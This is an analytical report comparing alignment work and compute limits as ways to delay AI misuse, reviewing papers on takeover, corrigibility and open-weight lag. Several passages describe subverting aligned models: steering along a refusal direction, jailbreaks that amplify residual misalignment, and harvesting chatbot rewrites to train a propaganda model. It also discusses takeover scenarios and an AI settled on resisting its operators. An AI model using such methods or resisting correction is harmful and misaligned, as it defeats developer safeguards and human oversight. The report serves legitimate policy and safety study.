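# Alignment or limits on compute: which delays the misuse of AI at lower cost?

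## What does it mean to say that alignment buys time against misuse?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what a chosen person or group wants. It grew largely out of a fear that very capable systems might pursue aims of their own and take control away from people, but it also bears on misuse, in which people use AI to hurt others. A developer that can steer its model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and a criminal who is refused has to spend time finding another route. People who study AI policy disagree about how long this delays misuse, what it costs, and whether governments could delay misuse longer by restricting the chips on which AI runs.

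Suppose an AI model can find unknown flaws in a power grid's control software and write code to exploit them. An extortionist with little technical skill asks it for help. It refuses, even after he rewords the request a few times, so for now he is no threat to the grid. Five months later, a rival company releases a model of about the same ability that is free to download and has not been trained to refuse anything. The extortionist no longer needs the original model, which still refuses. If a government had rationed the advanced chips needed to train such models, the rival might have finished a year later, or never. It might also have managed with fewer chips, since engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing.

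A user with no bad intentions has already taken a detour like the one in this story. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into the cybersecurity blocks on two US companies' models and switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Schneier complains that such blocks hinder defenders and so favour attackers. The episode also shows how short a detour can be, since an attacker could have made the same switch.

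### Obeying and refusing

The word "alignment" covers several aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three in the research literature: a system should reliably carry out the tasks people give it, its use should not worsen undesirable social trends, and its goals should not lead it to take over. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors helps with reliability, but someone who fears takeover may object because the same training makes a system with bad goals more competent.

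Alignment here has the plain sense given at the start. The alignment target is the person or group whose goals the system serves, and the definition does not require those goals to be good.

Obeying an operator is different from refusing harmful requests no matter who makes them. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. Because the early version was obedient, it suggested assassinating leaders of the AI field, by name, when a tester played the part of an anti-AI radical.

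Most refusals by today's chatbots are also obedience, to the developer rather than the user. Guest and colleagues define alignment as acting the way the developer intends. Since most developers do not want users to build bioweapons, a model well aligned to its developer is more likely to turn such users away. A model that also refused its own developer would need a standard that the developer could not simply overrule. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests.

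### Takeover and misuse

Takeover means AI systems disempowering humanity against the wishes of the people who built them. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes the usual scenario, in which systems with their own agenda and some freedom to act gain more and more control and eventually use the Earth for ends that damage people. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm. Its two forms differ in who does the harm.

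Malicious use is misuse by weak actors, such as criminals or terrorists, who gain new abilities. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987, drew more than 10,000 recruits and set out to bring about the apocalypse. Some members had scientific training. The cult made the nerve gas sarin, and by one historian's account police found enough to kill over four million people. Its attacks had limited success, though they killed dozens. Nielsen worries that advanced AI would give groups like this the competence most of them have lacked.

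Authoritarian use is misuse by rulers, officials or company leaders to seize, extend or entrench power. For example, a government might have a model read every citizen's messages for signs of dissent. A terrorist usually has to get past somebody else's model, but a ruler may own the model he uses. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", because if the party the system serves wants to do harm, better alignment helps it do so. Jha and colleagues use "malicious use" for both forms of misuse, so readers need to take care with the term when comparing texts.

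Richard Ngo questions the line between takeover and misuse in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. He points out that once AI systems act on their own, misusing one amounts to giving it a goal, and what follows looks much like what would happen if the system had chosen the goal itself. The technical work also overlaps, since finding a hidden trigger planted in a model resembles finding a model that will change course when it gets the chance. Ngo prefers to speak of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately.

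He is right about the overlap in methods, which makes costs harder to assign because one monitoring system can serve both purposes. The old distinction between misuse and takeover is still useful for a question about delay. Policy can try to delay a terrorist group's access to a capability, but an AI system that takes over already has the capability, so there is no access to delay.

### Compute and access

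Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Chips are physical objects, so governments can count and withhold them, which they cannot do with ideas or code. Few companies make the best chips. David Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) describes a supply chain that runs through the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with lenses from the German company Zeiss. Most finished chips go into data centres, which need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide.

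Compute limits are rules on who may have chips or how much compute a training run may use. A limit set at a fixed number of chips becomes less effective over time because algorithmic efficiency improves each year, meaning that it takes less compute to reach a given level of capability. The policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good laptop a couple of years later.

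Access limits work later, on models that already exist. They restrict who may use a powerful model or hold its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A company can let the public use a model through a website while keeping the weights, which leaves its filters and monitoring in place. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months.

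### Measuring the delay

The buffer is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and the date when a given harmful actor can use it. The term adapts Toner's "adaptation buffer", a window in which society can prepare its defences. Two further quantities follow from it:

added delay = buffer with a measure in place − buffer without it

cost per month of delay = cost of the measure ÷ added delay in months

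Cost can mean money, but also slower research, lost uses of AI or lost freedom. Anyone who gives a figure has to specify which of these it includes and who bears them.

Each actor has its own buffer and takes the quickest route open to it. As Adam Gleave says in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, "we're only as safe as the least safe model". This makes it hard to value a single measure, as the extortionist's case shows with invented numbers. Suppose he would need eight months to get round the safeguards on the original model. The rival's open-weight model would arrive after five months, or after twelve if the government limits chips.

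| Safeguards on the original model | Chip limits on the rival | His quickest route | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Original model, at once | 0 months |
| Yes | No | Rival's model | 5 months |
| No | Yes | Original model, at once | 0 months |
| Yes | Yes | Original model, once he gets round the safeguards | 8 months |

If the safeguards cost $500 million, then without chip limits each month of delay costs $100 million. Spending more to make the safeguards last two years would add no delay, because he would already have switched to the rival's model. Chip limits alone add no delay either, however much is spent on them, because he can use the original model from its first day. Combined with the safeguards, they add three months, and they would add seven if the original company never released its model to the public. The cost per month of delay for either measure therefore depends on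 what else is in force, and a comparison that ignores this can make either one look cheap.

Chip limits might also slow the original company. That would delay the dangerous capability, and the attack could come years later even if the buffer stayed the same length. Added delay as defined here doesn't include that gain, so an account of compute limits has to include the shift in dates separately. Nielsen fears that alignment has the opposite effect, because he thinks it makes the capability first appear sooner.

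There may also be no clear date to start counting from. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no buffer between the first expert-level AI scientist and the spread of AI agents, because capabilities develop unevenly and many developers in many countries are building AI at the same time. That prediction is about general ability, but the arrival of a narrow skill, such as attacking one kind of industrial software, is easier to date, though evaluators may still notice it late.

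### The claim and its authors

The disputed claim is that alignment lowers the risk of takeover and also delays misuse, but that limits on compute would delay misuse at lower cost.

People disagree about how much further alignment work can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. But if Dalrymple is right, further alignment work has less takeover risk left to remove, and the case for funding it depends more on its effect on misuse.

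In July 2023 the researcher Andy Matuschak wrote in *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk* that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values could still create a horrific bioweapon, so efforts to stop powerful AI from spreading would also be needed. He thought such efforts looked hard. That December, Guest and colleagues wrote that alignment reduces both accidents, including those in which systems pursue goals nobody wants, and misuse by a developer's customers. This is the earliest full statement of both benefits found for this report. They also recommended keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters and, more important in their view, away from the weights of powerful models. They proposed these limits as a complement to alignment and did not estimate the cost of a month of delay from either.

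In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk from the same month, Krueger said that safety is expensive and that alignment does not solve the problem. He gave the example of human oversight, where an organisation that stops to discuss its results takes weeks over decisions that an unsupervised system could make in milliseconds. He concluded that people "may need to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time". By 2026 he was arguing for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and wrote that the main thing consumers would give up is "just AI". Few writers come closer to calling compute limits cheap, though he does so by assuming that AI itself is worth little.

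Others share some of the premises but draw different conclusions. Nielsen thinks alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities by making AI products easier to sell, but he would put the effort into governance and defence outside the AI companies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, add that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, think that alignment deters casual troublemakers but is pointless against anyone with coding skill or a small budget. They conclude that the targets of misuse need stronger defences, not that governments should pause AI.

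A post by Itay Knaan Harpaz, *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), comes closest to making both statements together. He estimates that safety work at the leading companies gains at best between a few months and a couple of years before open models catch up, at a cost of billions of dollars. He proposes a full halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters, which he expects to cost trillions and thinks is worth it. The post is a software executive's draft for an opinion piece, and its estimates aren't based on a cost model.

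His own orders of magnitude count against the idea that limits delay misuse at a lower cost. The trillions for a halt are roughly a thousand times the billions for safety work. As a rough illustration, if safety work delays misuse by one year, a halt would have to delay it by more than about a thousand years to cost less per month. The halt might still be the better purchase, because it could also delay takeover and hold back actors whom refusals don't affect, but that argument concerns its benefits rather than its cost per month. None of these writers compares the cost per month of alignment with that of compute limits, so the comparison has to draw on their separate arguments. A rule milder than a halt would presumably cost far less than trillions, but it would also leave more chips with whoever trains the next open model.

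## Does alignment make misuse harder or easier?

Estimating the cost of a month of delay from alignment assumes that alignment delays misuse, but it might hasten misuse instead. A model that follows instructions well is more useful to everyone who gives it instructions, including extortionists. Training it to refuse them removes only part of the help they get from the rest of its training.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine this problem in *Philosophical Studies*. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean hypothetical future AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They think the same tension might exist for today's systems, with less at stake.

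### The dilemma

Their argument has three premises:

1. A misaligned AGI could well take over.
2. An aligned AGI would let the people it serves dominate everyone else.
3. Large-scale misuse needs an AI that reliably follows its user, so a misaligned AGI would be of little use to an aspiring dictator.

The dilemma needs the last premise, because success at alignment makes misuse worse only if misuse depends on alignment. If a dictator could use a misaligned AGI just as well as an aligned one, aligning it would remove the takeover risk and leave the misuse risk unchanged, which would be a clear improvement.

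The case for expecting AI takeover rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro made influential. Power and resources usually help an agent achieve its goals, so a very capable system with almost any goal has a reason to gather them and to stop people from interfering. Sharadin objected in 2024 that extreme amounts of power may not serve a goal any better than moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. "Maximize pleasure" has no natural stopping point, unlike "have fun tonight", and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals.

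Another objection is that an AGI might run on a bundle of learned habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. They answer that anything deserving the name AGI could plan, and that habits that survive training because they work could include grabbing power. They call the argument for takeover credible but not established. Still, the objections suggest that a system with limited goals, or one that acts mostly from habit, might be misaligned without being very likely to take over.

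### Whose goals?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also give a purely conceptual version of the misuse premise, taken from a 2023 article by the philosopher Simon Friederich. He wrote that a completely aligned AGI "by definition, tries to do what its operators want ...". Such a system would be far more capable than any person, so operators with sole control of it would have more power than any present technology gives anyone, and nothing inside the system would stop them from using that power against everyone else.

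Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this conclusion is too strong. An aligned AGI gives no weight to the goals of anyone outside its alignment target, which creates the danger of misuse. If the target is a company's board, nearly all of humanity is outside it. But the target could in principle include every being whose interests count morally, leaving nobody for the system to disregard. So it doesn't follow from the meaning of "alignment" that an aligned AGI threatens anybody.

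The reply is logically sound, but it slightly changes the meaning of alignment. Friederich defined alignment by the wishes of the operators, and a system that served everyone would often have to refuse its operators. It would also need a way to settle conflicts among billions of people who want incompatible things. Few companies have a commercial reason to build such a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that customers pay more for a system that does what they ask.

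They also weaken their own conceptual reply by raising a practical problem. Even if a developer aligned an AGI with everybody, someone with enough access could retrain it to serve a smaller group. A broad alignment target therefore protects people only as long as nobody can change it.

### Partial, static and dynamic alignment

Alignment comes in degrees, so it allows outcomes that the dilemma seems to rule out. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to take over but too unreliable for anyone to run a dictatorship with it. Or a system might follow a malicious user just long enough to carry out one catastrophic act, while remaining nearly as likely to take over as before. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show that both are conceivable but don't estimate how likely either is.

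It looks hard to deliberately build a powerful AI system that would neither take over nor help an aspiring dictator. Much of the protection against takeover would come from the system stopping when people tell it to and staying within the limits they set, but an aspiring dictator would want the same obedience. Developers would have to make the system safe in some other way, such as by giving it narrow goals that are soon satisfied.

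Besides varying in degree, alignment can be static or dynamic. A system has static alignment if its goals match its target's current goals, whether or not they would still match if the target's goals changed. It has dynamic alignment if its goals change along with the target's. Suppose a city government trains a system to reduce crime while obeying the privacy law of the day, and a new mayor then wants lists of everyone who has attended a protest. A dynamically aligned system would follow the new mayor and compile the lists, while the mayor would have to retrain or replace a system that was only statically aligned, because it would keep to its old goals.

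The static system looks better in this story because the city's new goals are worse than its old ones. If the city had changed its goals for a good reason, such as discovering that the system was harassing innocent people, the system's failure to change with it would be a defect. Over the years, the system's goals and the city's could diverge until the system counted as misaligned, and the takeover argument would then apply to it. Static alignment therefore raises the risk of takeover. But it lowers the risk of misuse, because a long criminal or political plan needs a system whose goals keep matching the planner's as they change. Dynamic alignment has the opposite effects. Static alignment doesn't rule out a single catastrophic misuse, since the system's goals need to match the user's only for as long as the act takes.

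Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current training produces static or dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow whatever instruction comes next looks dynamic, while training it on a fixed collection of people's preferences looks static. A commercial chatbot seems to be a mixture. It follows each new request from the user within limits that its developer set beforehand, and those limits delay the extortionist.

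### Learning from feedback

The abstract argument leaves open whether real alignment techniques make misuse easier. The most common techniques train a model on feedback. In the standard version, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that helpfulness and honesty both make a model better at spreading dangerous information, while harmlessness counteracts this. They suspect that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training.

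An experiment at the AI company Anthropic suggests that training a model only to be helpful can make it easier to misuse. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured how harmful the answers of 52-billion-parameter models became during training. They collected 256 answers from each model to each of 64 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and had another model score the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 4. The model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training, while those also trained for harmlessness became less harmful. The researchers thought the helpful model did worse in a related test probably because it had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax.

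Bai and colleagues caution that the scores may not be well calibrated, because the people whose ratings trained the scoring model graded differently. The models are also old, and the test measured their willingness to help more than whether the help would have worked. It still shows the direction of each effect, and the two are opposite, so "alignment training" as a whole has no single effect on misuse.

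Whether alignment training delays misuse or speeds it up also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extortionist would need nine months to get a working attack out of a raw model, which has learned everything he needs from a huge body of text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions. If the model were then trained to be helpful but not to refuse anything, he could have the attack on the first day. If it were also trained to refuse harmful requests, he would need five months. The full training therefore delays the attack by five months compared with the helpful model that refuses nothing, but lets him have it four months sooner than he would with the raw model.

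The helpful model is the right comparison when deciding whether to fund work on refusals, because companies will train models to be helpful regardless. The raw model is the fairer comparison when asking, as Nielsen does, whether the field of alignment has brought dangerous capabilities closer.

### An admission about cheap alignment

Constitutional AI, the method of Bai and colleagues, shows how a safety technique can help people who want to misuse AI. It replaces most human feedback about harm with sixteen written principles, whereas feedback training typically needed tens of thousands of human labels. The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi if asked. The researchers tell this model to criticise its answer using a principle and then rewrite it, and they train a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a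 model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its judgments replace human ratings of harm.

The researchers acknowledged that such methods "lower the barrier to training AI models that behave in ways their creators intend", and so also make it easier to train harmful systems. They thought the first stage might be especially easy to use, because it doesn't need the more demanding reinforcement learning of the second. They also worried that developers who need less human feedback might release systems that people have barely observed.

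Nothing in the procedure checks whether the principles are good. A group that wanted a model to recruit people to its cause could write principles that favour manipulation. If the group already had a capable model that it could retrain, the same loop of criticism and rewriting would push the model towards those principles.

Anthropic repeated the warning in its own summary of the method, and in the same list claimed that the method could make models more resistant to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Both effects can be real, since the resistance helps protect Anthropic's model from outside attacks, while the ease of training helps outsiders build their own models.

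### Steering, correction and robustness

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as the model processes text. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with, say, honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress that this works in either direction, so a tool for making a model more honest can also be used to make it lie.

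Who can do this depends on their access to the model. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer, anyone who steals the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do it. Retraining by feedback requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model. Jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers despite its training, requires only the ability to send it messages. Representation engineering therefore adds a good deal to what the owner of a closed model can do, but little to what an ordinary customer can.

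Corrigibility creates the sharpest conflict between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse. A corrigible system lets its operators change its goals or shut it down, which reduces the risk of takeover if its goals turn out wrong. But it accepts harmful changes as well as good ones, so whoever controls it can repurpose it to cause harm.

An AGI could instead have a settled goal of resisting misuse, and if it were far more capable than any human, it would probably succeed most of the time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see two difficulties: buyers don't want an assistant that resists them, and the training might only partly succeed because researchers hadn't anticipated every kind of misuse. The AGI could then follow instructions well enough to carry out someone's plans, but not resist misuse well enough to stop the wrong person from using it. Giving a system less independence reduces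 the risk of takeover, but it also leaves the system unable to refuse.

Of the approaches to alignment, robustness is the best for preventing misuse. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It doesn't give the model new goals or make it more obedient, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find no direct route from robustness to a misuse catastrophe, and success would close off jailbreaks. They do see an indirect risk, because people could not redirect a perfectly robust system if its first goals were bad. Robustness also protects whatever behaviour the developer chose, so a dictator's censorship model would become harder for dissidents to trick.

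Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that steering, corrigibility and feedback training for helpfulness all plausibly raise the risk of misuse, while robustness plausibly lowers it. They base this on how the techniques work and who has access to them. They didn't measure how much misuse any technique had caused or prevented, and they call the matter speculative. Their assessment also covers only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly.

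### Does alignment research help bad actors?

A broader complaint is that once researchers publish a better way to make models do what their developers intend, any developer can use it, including those with malicious intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a scenario in which one AGI stays well behaved, but someone uses the same techniques to align a second AGI with malicious goals, and the second causes a catastrophe. Safeguards on the first AGI, however good, would not prevent this.

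The best answer is that bad actors would get obedient models even without safety researchers, because companies have a strong commercial interest in systems that follow instructions and would develop the methods themselves. What safety researchers add, such as better refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, mostly makes misuse harder. If that is right, cutting their funding would leave criminals with models that are just as capable and less likely to refuse.

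This answer works less well for methods whose main attraction is that they are cheap. A large company can pay for tens of thousands of human labels and a small extremist group probably can't, so a method that doesn't need them helps the group more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious or irresponsible people. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, and think it could be worth pursuing even if it inevitably raised the risk of misuse, depending on how its benefits compare with the added risk.

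Fear of misuse can also lead a company to race. *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* describes a laboratory that considers itself responsible and worries mainly about what others would do with AGI. It has a reason to build a defensive AGI first and release as little as possible. Someone who worries about accidents and thinks alignment is hard would consider racing close to the worst thing the laboratory could do. Racing would leave the company less time for alignment, although limiting releases would keep its strongest models out of criminals' reach for longer.

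### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that a better-aligned model may be easier to misalign. To behave well, a model has to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and alignment training sharpens that distinction. Once the model represents the distinction separately from everything else it knows, an adversary may be able to reverse it without damaging the model's other abilities.

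They illustrate this with steering. Let v(x) be the model's internal state just before it gives a neutral answer to a prompt x about the war in Ukraine, and v⁺(x) its state just before it gives a pro-Putin answer. Then, approximately,

v⁺(x) = v(x) + C

where C is a list of numbers that stays the same whatever the prompt. An adversary who finds C can add it to the model's state and get propaganda in reply to an innocent question. In a strongly aligned model, on their account, the pro-Putin states lie well apart from the others, so the same shift works nearly every time. In a weakly aligned one the states overlap and the shift may miss. West and Aydin cite a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues whose title is *Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction*, which suggests that refusal itself might be open to the same treatment.

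Their next example is jailbreaks. Citing earlier theoretical work, they report that if any trace of misalignment remains in a model, a long enough prompt can amplify it. They argue that bringing misalignment closer to zero also sharpens the model's sense of good and bad, which gives jailbreaks more to exploit.

In the last example, the adversary edits the aligned model's output rather than the model itself. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a neutral sentence so that it justified Putin's attack, but it agreed to rewrite a pro-Putin sentence so that it no longer did. An adversary can repeat the second request to collect any number of matched pairs, then train a smaller open model on them to turn neutral sentences into pro-Putin ones. West and Aydin imagine an autocratic state that can't afford to train its own chatbot, so it sets up a website that forwards citizens' questions to a foreign chatbot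 and changes the slant of the answers before returning them.

The column is an opinion piece, and West and Aydin call for systematic research. They describe no experiment that compares how much effort it takes to subvert more aligned and less aligned models. The examples show that people can subvert aligned models, but without that comparison, it remains uncertain whether better alignment makes this easier.

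Alignment speeds up misuse only if an aligned model is easier to exploit than one that never refuses, and West and Aydin's examples of the paradox don't show that it is. The extortionist can simply ask a model that wasn't trained to refuse. If he first has to find a steering vector or write a long jailbreak, he loses some time, even if the model's good behaviour makes that step easier than it might have been.

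The editing attack can change the slant of an answer, but it can't supply an answer that the model withheld. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an editor has only the refusal to work on. To build the matched pairs, the adversary would already need a stock of correct recipes. So the attack matters for propaganda and censorship, but much less for weapons.

Robustness research comes closest to a remedy, because it tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under hostile inputs. An agent that aims to resist misuse might also notice an attempted jailbreak. West and Aydin point out that neither helps against the editor, which operates outside the aligned model.

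### Is misaligned AI useless to bad actors?

The dilemma still depends on its third premise, that large-scale misuse needs an AI that reliably follows its user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard and in many cases perhaps impossible, because alignment makes AI predictable and useful. That may be true of a system with no alignment at all, but no company would want to sell one. The systems criminals can get follow instructions fairly well and sometimes go wrong, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a partly aligned system could be enough for a single catastrophe.

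How much reliability a bad actor needs depends on the length of his plan. Suppose, for example, that every step has to succeed, the steps are independent, and he can't retry a failed one.

| Chance that the AI does what he wants at each step | Plan with 1 step succeeds | Plan with 50 steps succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% |

Better alignment barely helps someone carry out a single attack, but it greatly helps with a long plan, such as a plot to control a country for decades, because an unreliable system has many more chances to ruin the plan. In practice, attackers can retry failed steps, which narrows the gap.

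A user who can check an AI's work also has less need to trust it. In the forum discussion *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, one contributor holds that alignment becomes a problem mainly when people can't fully verify what an AI produces. The contributor also expects malicious people to do serious harm with systems well short of AGI, significantly earlier than AGI does so through misalignment. The extortionist can check the AI's work by running the attack code on a copy of the control software. If it fails, he can ask again, so it makes no difference to him what goals the model has, if any.

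Checking a model's instructions is harder in chemistry and biology. A cult that follows faulty instructions for a nerve agent may learn of the fault when its own members fall ill, or may never learn why the product didn't work. An unreliable model therefore gives some protection, especially against novices who can't recognise a mistake. But it would be strange to depend on that unreliability, because it would also hamper people working on antidotes and detectors.

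Bad actors also differ in how much they mind losing control. A ruler who wants to stay in power has strong reason to fear a system that might turn on him, but an apocalyptic group like Aum Shinrikyo might not be deterred by the risk of its AI doing further damage. Fear of losing control should therefore hold back authoritarian use much more than malicious use. Making AI more reliable could give a ruler the control he needs, while leaving it unreliable would delay many criminals and terrorists only a little. Any long delay for them has to come from the model's refusals and other safeguards, and depends on how long these hold.

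## How long do a model's safeguards keep malicious users out?

A company that runs its model on its own servers can protect it from malicious users in four ways. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests. It can add filters, which are separate programs that check each request before the model answers and each answer before the user sees it. It can monitor what customers ask over weeks or months and ban those who seem to be planning harm. It can also guard the model's weights, because a thief who copies them escapes the filters and monitoring.

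Account monitoring makes up for a weakness in refusals and filters, which are mostly based on one request at a time. The extortionist's questions about the power grid's software might look like a maintenance engineer's until someone reads two hundred of them together. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that this makes it far easier to identify malicious use afterwards than to build safety into the model. Analysts have more information, and a completed attack is evidence of what the account was for. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. But monitoring may catch the extortionist only after he has what he needs, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well it works.

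### Three routes to the same capability

A malicious user can break a model's safeguards, switch to a comparable model that lacks them, or train a model himself. The quickest route sets his buffer:

buffer = the shortest of (time to break the safeguards, wait for a comparable model without them, time to train one)

In a hypothetical case, a model's safeguards would keep a malicious user out for 12 months, and he would need 30 months to train an equally capable model of his own. If an open-weight model of the same ability is released after 4 months, he switches to it, so the safeguards delay him by 4 months.

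The average life of a model's safeguards can be a misleading measure of how long they delay a malicious user. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to fail after 2 months or 22, for an average of 12, and the user switches to an alternative after 4 months. He waits 2 months in the first case and 4 in the second, or 3 on average. If the safeguards always lasted 12 months, he would wait 4. An early failure shortens the delay, but safeguards that last unusually long don't make up for it, because he has already switched.

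Few criminals could train a comparable model, though the computing is relatively cheap. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. That is roughly an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored only slightly higher on Epoch's overall index. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (both assumed for illustration), the computing would cost about $8 million. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add to that, and a criminal group would have to find people with rare skills who were willing to work for it. A government can do all this, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, but most criminals and terrorists can realistically only break a model's safeguards or switch to another model.

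Malicious users could also switch to a stolen copy of a model or a rival company's product with weak safeguards, so they don't always have to wait for an open-weight release. An open-weight model counts as unguarded even if its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove its safeguards cheaply.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

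Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The scores are rough, with a plausible range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6.

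The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a lag of four months may understate the gap in ability between open and closed models. An average over many benchmarks is also a poor measure of any one dangerous skill.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured one such skill, hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before its release. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One attack, on a company with about 20 machines, has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2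 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just under seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

These results give AISI's range of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for the open-weight models it tested through most of 2025. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulations. The simulations also lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected real network. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

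The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached similar results for the same model. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch has since added a hacking estimate, dated 16 October 2026, for Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
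|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months (from release dates) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months (from release dates) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's lag shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's general lag grew by a month. The difference is probably partly due to timing, since the gap widens when a closed company makes a leap and narrows when a strong open-weight model comes out. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If they did at the same pace, they would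 match the two closed models between August and November 2026.

In June, open-weight models had not yet caught up with the strongest closed models at hacking. In its full assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models." *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far in claiming that month that freely available models had closed the gap, which would leave little point in restricting Mythos. The claim was closer to the truth by August, when Axios reported the arrival of GLM-5.3 in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Epoch's October estimate still puts that model half a year behind.

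Price does little to lengthen the wait. At advertised prices, one full attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who wants complete privacy may have to wait longer, until a comparable model runs on a computer they can keep at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that this wait is a year or less.

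### Some safeguards are much stronger than others

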